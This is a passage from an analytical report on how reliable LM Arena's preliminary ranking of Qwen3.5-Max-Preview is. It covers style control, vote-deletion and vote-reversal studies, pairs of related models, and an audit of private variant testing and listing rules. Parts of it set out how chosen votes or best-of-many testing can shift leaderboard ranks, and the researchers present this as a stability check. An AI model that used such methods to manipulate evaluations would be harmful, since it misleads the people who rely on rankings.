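LM Arena publishes its own measure of this uncertainty, called the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Qwen's interval ran from 1455 to 1473. Seven models in the March table had intervals entirely above that range, so its best possible rank was eighth. In CodeSOTA's top 30, 26 other models had intervals that reached above 1455, so its worst possible rank was about 27th, or slightly lower if the intervals of any models outside the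 top 30 also reached above 1455.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that standard, Qwen's model was tied with the best model from each of the four Chinese rivals, including Baidu. This test is more cautious than the one in the table above, because it allows both scores to be at the least favourable ends of their ranges at once. Qwen's model was "first in China" by published score, but under either test the votes did not establish that it was better than ByteDance's or Zhipu's.

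### Style control

Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the fit can attribute part of a win to the way an answer looks. The first version used four features:

- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of headings
- the number of bold passages
- the number of lists

For each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens then counts as almost the same length as one of 500, while 40 tokens counts as much longer than 20, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then normalises the results to put the features on a common scale. With θ for a model's strength before conversion to points, the formula becomes:

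```
log-odds that A wins = (θ_A − θ_B)
                       + g1 × length difference
                       + g2 × heading difference
                       + g3 × bold difference
                       + g4 × list difference
```

The computer estimates the four g values together with the strengths, using the same votes. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, g1 rises, and models that write long answers get less credit for those wins. The resulting score estimates how a model would do against opponents whose answers had the same length and formatting.

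LMSYS found that length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When it left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers also contain more lists. If LMSYS normalised by dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally good one about 56 percent of the time. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points, more than the gap between Qwen's model and the top of the March table. The coefficients come from 2024 models, so the effect may have been different in 2026.

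When LMSYS first applied the correction, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The list without style control favors longer answers, so Alibaba Cloud was wrong to call it "independent of response style". Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one model's answers are usually longer by the one standard deviation above. Without style control, the extra wins from length raise the wordier model's estimated strength, putting it about 43 points ahead. With style control, the length term accounts for those wins, and the models score about the same.

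Chance is unlikely to explain why Qwen's model rises from 15th place to sixth when style control is removed, because both lists use the same votes and most of the luck in those votes affects both. If every other score in the March table had stayed the same, the model would have needed about 21 more points to reach sixth place. By the 2024 coefficient, answers about half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would be enough. This only roughly illustrates the size of the style effect, because the other scores would have changed too.

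The move doesn't prove that the model's answers were padded. LMSYS notes that length can accompany quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question explains each step. A voter may then prefer the longer answer because it is better, but the regression still attributes some of that preference to length. To the extent that this happened with Qwen's model, 15th place was too low.

Style control can also remove too little of style's effect on votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, which the four original features miss. If Qwen's model gained votes from a friendly tone, a correction for length and formatting would leave that gain in its score. Arena acknowledges that even the extended version is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

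An experiment could separate these explanations, for example by showing some voters the original answer and others the same content with less formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. The ranks alone are also not evidence of Alibaba's intentions, since a model can pick up a wordy style without anyone training it to win votes.

LM Arena doesn't apply the style correction to every leaderboard. In August 2025 it went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its leaderboard of models that search the web, because style affected votes there differently.

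### Votes from direct chats, May 2026

When LM Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats on 12 May, it had to change the formula because it had found two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so a user who had been chatting with a Claude model was more likely to choose another Claude model.

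LM Arena corrects for both as it does for style, by adding a term to the formula for each. The company term, for example, removes the average advantage a model gets from continuing a conversation that another model from the same company began. Like style control, these terms remove an average effect, so the correction can be inaccurate if the advantage is much larger for some companies than for others.

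The new votes also contain no ties, because LM Arena uses only those in which the user picked one of the two answers. This could spread the scores out slightly, since ties pull two models' scores together. In the earlier example, where a fifth of battles ended in ties, leaving out the ties would widen the gap between Qwen's model and the leader from 38 points to about 47. The effect on the real leaderboard should be much smaller, because direct-chat votes are only part of the total.

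A model's score can therefore change even when the model does not. Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking scored 1502±6 in March and 1505±4 in August, according to IT之家. Chance could easily produce a three-point rise, but so could the new votes, the new correction terms or a different set of opponents. Fixing one old model's score at 1114 doesn't prevent this, because it sets the level of the scale but still lets the gaps between models change. Subtracting Qwen's 1464 from a later model's score mixes progress with changes in the measurement. A fairer comparison takes both scores from the same copy of the leaderboard.

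## Re-analyses of the votes: how stable such ranks are

The intervals around LM Arena's scores account for chance in which votes come in. They don't show whether a rank depends on a few unusual votes, or whether a single score per model is a good summary. Researchers can check both by recomputing rankings from the samples of votes that LM Arena has published. These samples are older than Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, so the studies below test the ranking method and not Alibaba's model.

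### Removing a few votes

In August 2025, Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top of the ranking. They used 57,477 votes from the period when two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 held first and second place. Deleting two votes, or 0.0035 percent, was enough to swap them.

Nobody could find those two votes by trying every combination. According to MIT News' *Study*, an article about the research, there are more than 10^194 ways to choose just 57 votes from a set of this size. The researchers used a shortcut instead:

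1. They fit the scores to all the votes as usual.
2. For each vote, they estimate how much the gap between two chosen models would change without it.
3. They delete the votes that do most to keep the two models in their current order.
4. They recalculate all the scores from the remaining votes and check whether the order has really changed.

The second step is an approximation, because it treats each vote's effect as separate from the others and adds the effects up. In the simplest case, where a model has n votes against opponents of about its own strength, deleting one vote moves its score by roughly this many points:

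```
174 × (predicted chance of winning − actual result) / (n / 4)
```

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so deleting a loss raises the model's score. Surprising results have the most influence. The average model in this data set had about 1,800 votes. For such a model, deleting a loss to an equal opponent adds about 0.2 points, and deleting a loss in a battle it had an 85 percent chance of winning adds about 0.3.

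The two votes that Huang and colleagues found were surprises of this kind. One user had asked how to package Python code and another had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. Both preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of GPT-4-0125-preview. The researchers showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which thought a typical user would have chosen GPT-4's answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked on the wrong answer, not paid attention or honestly been unsure. (The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version was ahead, but deleting two of this version's losses could only have helped it.)

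Further down, deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten. The top three were more stable and took 29 deletions. The researchers also tested other sets of votes, including some from LM Arena's specialised leaderboards and one from basketball:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Deletions that change the group tied for first |
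|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | not reported |
| LM Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| LM Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| LM Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

MT-bench uses 80 prepared questions, and its judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and skilled judges made its ranking more robust. Another likely reason is that MT-bench compared only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

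In a follow-up test, the researchers found that a larger lead takes more deleted votes to overturn. Changing the leader took 38 deletions when they left out every battle involving the second-placed model, and 63 when they left out the models from second to fifth place. That is still only about 0.1 percent of the votes, so even a larger lead can depend on very few of them if they are chosen to overturn it.

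Random deletions have much less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the text votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 trials. With 0.1 percent removed, it stayed first in 97 percent of trials. In every other data set they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials at 1 percent.

One objection is that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied before any votes were deleted. By the formula above, deleting two surprising losses would raise a model with an average number of votes by less than a point, far less than the margins LM Arena reports. LM Arena wrote in November 2025 that it had always published intervals with the scores and shown the ties they imply. Its earlier reply to a different study, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, argued that scores of 1069 and 1054 with overlapping intervals differed only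 by the expected noise. On this view, swapping two nearly tied models changes the published order but not what the votes had established.

This answers the two-vote result well, but it only partly answers the last column of the table. There the researchers counted models as tied when their intervals overlapped, and 29 deletions still changed which text models shared first place. That test is also fairly easy to fail, because the group in first place changes if one more model's interval just touches the leader's, even if no new model is clearly best. This is probably why the search ranking changed after fewer deletions on this test than on the simple one.

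The intervals are calculated on the assumption that votes are independent samples from a stable population, but some people vote many times, and similar people may ask similar questions. Huang and colleagues don't need that assumption when they delete votes, because they test only how much the result depends on particular votes in their data. The fourth step of their method rules out false alarms, but the shortcut can miss groups of votes that matter only in combination, so a ranking that passes the test may still be fragile.

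### Reversing votes, adding votes and retiring models

In May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the method in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They used the same 57,477 text votes and six other data sets. As well as deleting votes, they reversed some, added new ones and removed whole models.

Reversing votes was the most effective change, since it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Changing the leader took three reversals, five deletions or nine additions. Huang and colleagues had needed only two deletions on the same data. The difference may arise because both groups' searches find a number of votes that is enough to change the leader, but not always the smallest such number.

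They then set a much stricter test, in which one model had to overtake another by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Across the data sets, this took about 13 times as many changes. For the text votes, they studied the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, where two deletions reversed the order and 19 met the stricter test. However, they had chosen the boundary in each data set where the stricter test was closest to being met, so these figures describe a weak point of the ranking rather than a typical one. Some other rankings were more stable. For the web development votes, meeting the stricter test took 342 deletions, over 3 percent of the total.

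The order as a whole hardly changed. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. After 30 reversals chosen to do as much damage as possible, tau was still about 0.985, and after 30 such deletions it was about 0.994. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so about 15 pairs changed order after the reversals and about six after the deletions. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

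Removing a whole model changed the ranks far more. When the researchers removed the most influential model and all its battles, which made up 6.2 percent of the votes, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, by up to ten places. LM Arena retires old models, so a model that did unusually well or badly against a retired opponent can change rank when those battles disappear.

The calculation that finds influential votes could also help someone push a chosen model up or down. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested this on stored data and found their approach more efficient than an earlier one. It would be harder for an outsider on the live site, who couldn't delete or reverse other people's votes, wouldn't see the models' names before voting and would have to get past the site's filters. The researchers mainly recommend the method as a check that a site could use to decide when to report a rank cautiously,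 delay an update or collect more votes.

More votes help, especially well-chosen ones. In the same study, adding 25 battles between carefully selected pairs increased the number of votes by only 0.04 percent but reduced a measure of the total uncertainty by about 1 percent. However, the researchers note that their uncertainty measures leave out biased judging and differences between prompts, and that their estimates become less reliable when many votes change at once.

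### Can one score predict every match?

Both of those studies assume that each model has a single strength and examine how firmly the votes determine it. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested that assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, published in October 2026 and revised in November.

The assumption comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose axiom states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Suppose users prefer model A to model B by odds of 3 to 2, and model B to model C by the same odds. If each model has a single strength, the odds multiply, so users must prefer A to C by 9 to 4, or about 69 percent of the time. If they chose among all three at once, they would pick A, B and C in the proportions 9, 6 and 4, and the odds of A over B would still be 3 to 2.

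In the best-known counterexample to Luce's axiom, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and then the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom implies that the commuter should now choose each option a third of the time. But the commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, because the new bus competes almost entirely with the old one.

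LM Arena shows only two answers at a time, but near-copies are a problem there too. Suppose an old version of a model wins 50 of 100 battles against a rival and the new version wins 52. If each model has a single score, those results imply that the new version beats the old one 52 percent of the time. But if the new version gives nearly the same answers with a few mistakes corrected, users who see the two side by side have little else to judge by and might choose the new version 60 percent of the time.

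Bakshi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They labelled pairs of models as related or unrelated before looking at the votes. Then they estimated how much the score gap between related models would have to be multiplied to explain the results of their direct battles. A multiplier of 1 means the ordinary prediction is right.

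| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | With ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes or tiers of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 |

For example, Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters beat the one with 8 billion in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 decisive battles, but their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3 percent. On LM Arena's scale, those rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points.

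The main multipliers leave out ties, which are more common between related models. In the last column, ties count as half wins, as they do on LM Arena, and the effect is roughly half as large or less. The main multipliers therefore overstate the error in LM Arena's own predictions.

The pattern looks real, because it remained when the researchers restricted the votes to English prompts, removed duplicates or allowed every model's score to change from week to week. Unrelated models that joined the site within two weeks of each other did not show it, so it isn't simply an effect of launching at the same time. A smaller set of votes from 2025 suggested the same pattern, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, although none was precise enough to be convincing alone. In that set, models that worded their answers similarly also had more decisive battles.

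The cause is less clear. To test Luce's axiom directly, the researchers needed choices among three answers, so they used four language models as judges instead of people. When they replaced an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the other two, the odds of the judges choosing the remaining answer over the copied one rose by about 10 percent. This is the bus effect, in which the copy takes votes mostly from the answer it resembles. But when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average effect shrank to about 3 percent and could have been zero. Part of the effect may therefore come from related models doing well and badly on the same prompts.

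None of this changes the leaderboard's order much. About 89 percent of the votes were between unrelated models, for which the ordinary predictions worked well. After Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships, no model moved by more than eight points or three places. When they applied the correction to newer models, it did not clearly improve predictions of head-to-head results.

The finding matters more to a company checking whether its new model beats its old one. In a simulation, predictions based on battles with other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off however many votes the researchers added. About 260 direct battles between the two models were enough to get within three points.

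### Applying the results to Qwen3.5-Max-Preview

None of the three studies examined Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, so applying their results to it is an inference. The inference uses the March scores and the simple formula for a vote's influence. It assumes that the model faced opponents of about its own strength and that their scores stay fixed.

With 4,300 votes, deleting one of the model's wins lowers its score by about 0.08 points. The following table shows roughly how many carefully chosen deletions it would take to change its position:

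| Change | Gap in points | Votes to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Fall level with ByteDance's best model | 2 | 25 wins (0.6%) |
| Fall level with Zhipu's | 9 | 110 wins (2.5%) |
| Fall level with Baidu's | 12 | 145 wins (3%) |
| Draw level with OpenAI's | 21 | 245 losses (6%) |
| Draw level with the overall leader | 38 | 420 losses (10%) |

Deleting about 25 votes would therefore have been enough to overturn Alibaba Cloud's claim to first place in China. Because LM Arena rounds its published scores, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 37. Reversing votes instead of deleting them would take about half as many. The real numbers may also be lower because LM Arena gives some battles more weight than others.

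Arena's reported 15th place is about as fragile. Deleting roughly 40 wins, just under 1 percent, would have put the model behind Grok 4.1 in 19th place. Deleting 40 votes at random would typically move its score by only half a point. That could easily swap its place with GPT-5.3 Chat, which had the same rounded score, but would rarely put it behind ByteDance.

That lead survives random deletion but is still well within the margin of error, so it may not be real. The larger gaps are more secure, and Alibaba's place behind the four American companies does not depend on a few unusual votes.

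The problem with related models hardly affects these comparisons. It doesn't apply to Qwen against ByteDance, whose models are unrelated, but it could apply to Qwen3.5-Max-Preview against Alibaba's open 397-billion-parameter model, which was 12 points lower. Under the ordinary formula, the preview has a 51.7 percent chance of winning a battle against the open model. Multiplying the gap by 1.26, the multiplier for sizes or tiers of one generation, raises that to 52.2 percent. Alibaba would need direct battles between the two models to find out whether users notice a bigger difference.

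## Audits of pre-release testing and the rules for previews

The re-analyses take the published votes as given. But companies decide which models to enter and which scores to make public, and LM Arena decides how often each model appears and whether it belongs on the leaderboard. These decisions matter for Qwen3.5-Max-Preview because LM Arena marked its score as preliminary. Users had voted on the model while it was unreleased, so Alibaba could learn how it was doing before the public did.

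### The main audit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the battles came from data that LM Arena had published. To catch unreleased models too, the researchers collected 5,800 random battles from the live site in early 2025, recording which models took part and how they answered questions about their identity. They later presented the audit at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

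Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and the other five worked at universities. They disclose this, and say the project began when LM Arena seemed to be showing Cohere's Aya Expanse model in too few battles. They asked the organisers about it in November 2024 and learned in the discussions that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model. LM Arena also has an interest in the dispute, because it now earns its money from the companies it ranks. Much of the dispute, however, is about numbers that readers can check.

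### Testing many variants and publishing one

In pre-release testing, LM Arena privately tells the company how its code-named model scored. Arena adds the score to the public leaderboard only if the company decides to release the model and it meets the listing rules. A company can therefore enter ten variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other nine scores unpublished.

Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta variants on the site in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Including variants on LM Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, Meta had 43. Google had ten between January and March, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. The researchers think Google is unlikely to have led twice in one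 week without testing several variants at the same time.

LMArena replied that none of this was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It said it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped xAI or OpenAI test.

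This reply is only partly convincing. The 2024 rules (LMSYS, 2024) described anonymous testing, private results and a company's right to withdraw a model, but they did not mention testing many variants of one model in parallel, so a company could easily have missed that option. LM Arena promised in its reply to state the permission explicitly, and did so a few weeks later. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere, which ran nine tests, had tested nothing privately before 2025 and entered variants that year to measure the advantage.

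One of these experiments used two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The researchers entered both without telling LM Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LM Arena was right that a 17-point gap is within the expected noise, since the margin of error on the difference is about 30 points. But the researchers' point was that a company can enter the same model twice, keep the higher score and gain several places.

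They also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere's internal tests had rated highly. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so it probably reflects a real preference among users rather than chance. LM Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

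### Luck and quality in the best score

The gain from testing several variants therefore comes partly from luck and partly from quality. The highest-scoring variant is more likely than the others to have had a favourable set of votes, but it is also more likely to be one that users really like. Only the luck makes its score a misleading estimate of what users prefer.

Singh and colleagues and LM Arena gave very different estimates of how much testing multiple variants raises a score. One summary in the Singh paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20. The two figures cannot describe the same simulation, because 20 variants should yield a larger gain than ten. LM Arena replied that the researchers had drawn random scores around an average of 1200 and chosen the spread themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points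 after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

The 100-point figure is hard to believe for variants of one model. Their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, more than the gap between first and 26th place in the March table. But even LM Arena's figure of 11 points matters in a part of the table where two points separated the best Chinese models.

The luck can be calculated directly for Qwen's model. Its interval of ±9 corresponds to a standard error of 9/1.96, or about 4.6 points. Suppose a company tests N equally good variants, each with that standard error, and keeps the best score. On average, the score will be too high by:

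```
gain = c(N) × 4.6
```

Here c(N) is the average of the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table shows the same gain for a score with only 1,000 votes, the minimum LM Arena required in 2026. With that many votes, the margin is about ±21.5.

| Variants tested | c(N) | Gain at ±9 | Gain at 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
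| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 9 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10 | 25 |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, this method gives about 14 points, reasonably close to LM Arena's 11. The published interval doesn't include this gain because it is calculated as if the model had been the only variant tested.

When the variants differ in quality, luck accounts for less of the gain. If their true scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the best of five would score about 13 points above the group's average, and about 11 of those points would reflect a real difference in quality. Companies usually test variants because they expect them to differ, so the figures in the table are closer to an upper limit on the effect of luck than to a typical value.

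Subtracting a five-point gain from the score of Alibaba's Qwen model would put ByteDance's model first among Chinese models. But correcting only Alibaba's score would be unfair, because its rivals may have benefited in the same way. ByteDance's entry was also a preview, and Arena lists three dated previews of Baidu's Ernie 5.0 on the text leaderboard before the version that was there in March.

Neither Alibaba nor LM Arena has disclosed how many variants Alibaba tested before 19 March. In 2025, Arena named Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the large companies in its testing programme, but did not say how many models each had entered. If Alibaba tested only one variant, it could not have chosen the best of several scores, but it could still have withdrawn the model after a poor result. The option to withdraw gives any company a milder form of the same advantage.

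As LM Arena pointed out, new votes remove the lucky part of a score because they are independent of the company's earlier choice. If Alibaba had chosen its model after 4,300 votes with a lucky gain of five points, another 4,300 votes would have reduced the gain to between two and three points. Another 40,000 would have left about half a point. A score computed only from the new votes would not include the gain.

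### Unequal sampling and access to data

The audit also measured how often LM Arena showed each company's models. In early 2025, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles. The daily peak was 22 percent for an xAI model, 17.9 percent for a Meta model and 3.3 percent for a Reka model.

LM Arena answered that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to make the site more enjoyable to use. In May 2025, it published weights of 5 for a new model until it had collected 3,000 votes, 3 for the ten highest-ranked models, and 1 for most others (LMArena, 2025). A company that often releases strong models will get many battles under these rules without any favouritism, though the rules still give it an advantage over a company that releases one model a year.

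More battles narrow the interval around a model's score and give the company more data, but they do not raise the score by themselves, because LM Arena corrects for uneven pairing. A company that serves its model to LM Arena from its own computers receives every prompt that users send to the model. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

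By the audit's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data from the site and Google 19.2 percent. The 83 models with open weights had together received 29.7 percent. Another 8.9 percent had gone to 41 fully open models, which roughly means that their developers had also released the training data and code. LM Arena called the figure for open models wrong and put their share of the leaderboard at 40.9 percent. But the audit's two groups add up to 38.6 percent, so most of the disagreement is about what counts as open. On either count, proprietary models had about 60 percent.

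To find out whether such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, keeping the amount of training the same but varying the share of data from LM Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

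| Share of training data from LM Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve, which suggests that the versions had learned to answer the kind of question people ask on LM Arena. LM Arena objected that the result did not measure gains on the live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a fixed test with no human votes.

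That objection is fair about the size of the gain. Going from 23.5 to 49.9 percent against the same opponent would be a rise of about 200 points on LM Arena's scale, and nobody has shown a gain that large with real votes. The gain would probably also be smaller for a company like Alibaba, which already has chat data from its own users. Still, training on a site's prompts should help at least a little with similar prompts later.

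There is also disagreement about how closely later prompts resemble earlier ones. Singh and colleagues looked at 197,217 prompts that Cohere had received through its connection to the site. Of those from December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January, or 9 percent counting very close matches. LM Arena reported that around 70 percent of each month's prompts were new and argued that this made it impossible for a model to prepare for them. That argument is too strong, because a new prompt can still resemble old ones in subject and style. However, because LM Arena filters out duplicates, memorising answers to stock questions would help a model little.

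Alibaba presumably had access to such data too. Under its April 2026 rules, Arena gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve the models. How much data Alibaba received and whether it trained on any of it are not public.

The audit's last finding was that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LM Arena had officially retired only 47. Of the 205, 64 percent were open models. LM Arena agreed to keep a public list of retired models and started one in June 2025.

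### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over an unreleased model began a few weeks before the audit appeared. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The entry's full name was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Many users assumed it was the model Meta had just released for download, but soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the version used in the leaderboard's battles.

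In a statement of 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), LM Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could see what voters had liked. It also said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and change its rules.

This problem is different from lucky selection. More votes would have made the experimental model's score more precise, but that score still wouldn't have been a reliable measure of the model people could use. Style control doesn't fully solve the problem either, because its original features don't cover emoji or a friendly tone.

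### Preliminary scores and other new rules

On 27 May 2025, LM Arena changed its policy to state that every company could test several variants. It also began marking scores as "provisional", but only if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stayed until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. A company that tested exactly ten variants could therefore publish the best score without the mark, although at a margin of ±9, chance is expected to raise that score by about seven points.

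LM Arena broadened the rule on 18 September 2025 by introducing the "preliminary" label. The label applies to any model that users tested anonymously before its release, even if it was the company's only variant. It stays until "enough fresh votes" have come in, but LM Arena doesn't say how many that is. The label doesn't change the score, because the earlier votes still count. LM Arena can exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on several leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

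The "preliminary" label on a score is easily lost when people repeat the score. Alibaba Cloud's announcement did not mention that the model's score of 1464 was preliminary, so a reader who saw only the announcement would have had no reason to suspect it.

LM Arena did not adopt the two recommendations that would have dealt with selection most directly. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score and prohibit withdrawals, and to limit each company to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. Under the April 2026 policy, companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. If LM Arena had published the number of variants beside each score, readers could have used the table above to estimate the effect for Qwen.

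LM Arena also seems to have gone back on a promise about data. In May 2025 it promised that, starting in July, it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, with model names, so that outsiders could reproduce the scores. By April 2026 its policy committed it to publishing only a fraction of the data.

### Whether the preview met the listing rules

Under the policy of May 2025, LM Arena listed a model only if the public could use it in at least one of three ways:

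- by downloading its weights
- through an API, a connection that lets other people's software use the model, with published prices and documentation
- through a widely available service, such as the ChatGPT website

LM Arena said that year that people should be able to "verify results through their own testing". Many models with "preview" in their names meet this requirement. Google, for example, often sells access to models it still calls previews.

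Qwen3.5-Max-Preview does not seem to have met it. Alibaba kept the weights closed, and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no API, chat service or release date in its announcement. The most explicit statement about access comes from *Qwen Max*, a page on the unofficial fan site qwen-ai.pages.dev. According to that page, around the beginning of April the model was not on Alibaba's Qwen Chat website or its DashScope API, and users could not select it anywhere.

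The fan site isn't a good source on the model's design. For instance, it credits the preview with the speed gain that Alibaba reported for the open 397-billion-parameter model. But it is probably right about whether the model appears in a menu, because that is much easier to check and an enthusiast's site has good reason to announce a new Qwen model that people can try.

If so, LM Arena listed a model that its May 2025 rules excluded. It may have made an exception, or it may have changed the rules by then. The 30 April 2026 version of the rules includes a fourth way onto the leaderboard, called "public early release on Arena", meant for models that are not yet available elsewhere.

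The policy's wording on 19 March is uncertain. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chatbot software, describes the policy as of 11 April. It mentions a minimum of 1,000 votes and a rule that at least 20 percent of battles must be between publicly available models. Neither is in the May 2025 version, but both are in the version of 30 April, so LM Arena had revised the policy at least once in between. The guide does not mention early releases, so the rule on them may not have existed yet, or the guide may have left it out.

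The following table compares what is known about Qwen's model with the conditions for an early release. The dates are based on the assumption that LM Arena released the score on 19 March and that the April wording already applied.

| Condition in the April 2026 policy | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview |
|---|---|
| People can use the model in direct chat on LM Arena from the start | Not established |
| The company publicly promises general access within two weeks | No such promise in Alibaba Cloud's announcement |
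| General access follows, here by 2 April | No sign of it around 1 April |
| The company confirms in writing that it will release the same model | Not public |
| LM Arena marks the score as preliminary | Yes |
| LM Arena has access to the model for at least 30 days, here until 18 April | Not public |

The preliminary label fits an early release, but it could also fit a model that users had tested anonymously under the older rules. The only other evidence about direct chat is a Reddit user's report, relayed by AI-Radar, that a preview of Qwen 3.5 Max was available on LM Arena. This evidence is weak because the user may have chosen the model by name in direct chat or seen its name after voting in a battle. If direct chat was open to everyone, the fan site was wrong to say that nobody could select the model anywhere.

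The second and third conditions are more informative. Alibaba Cloud ended its announcement with "Stay tuned!", which is not a promise to release the model within two weeks, though it may have made that promise elsewhere, such as on social media. If the model was not generally available by 2 April, LM Arena should have removed it, but MUFG's copy of the leaderboard from 8 April still included it.

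The two-week rule may not have existed yet, LM Arena may have been slow to enforce it, or Alibaba may have opened access in early April without attracting much attention. The public record does not show which explanation is right. Cases like this may also have led LM Arena to write the detailed conditions in the April version, though LM Arena has not said so.

LM Arena tightened the wording again later in 2026. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires an API or service to be available globally, so a model that only customers in China could use would no longer qualify.

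### Whether Alibaba ever released the model

LM Arena's changelog lists no finished Qwen3.5-Max, but it records only what joins LM Arena's own leaderboards, so it can't rule out a release elsewhere. However, Alibaba usually enters its main models soon after they come out, and other Qwen previews had finished versions on the site within weeks:

| Preview | First listed | Finished version | First listed |
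|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-max-preview | 8 September 2025 | qwen3-max-2025-09-23 | 30 September 2025 |
| qwen3.6-plus-preview | 2 April 2026 | qwen3.6-plus | 20 April 2026 |
| qwen3.7-max-preview | 14 May 2026 | qwen3.7-max-20260517 | 25 May 2026 |

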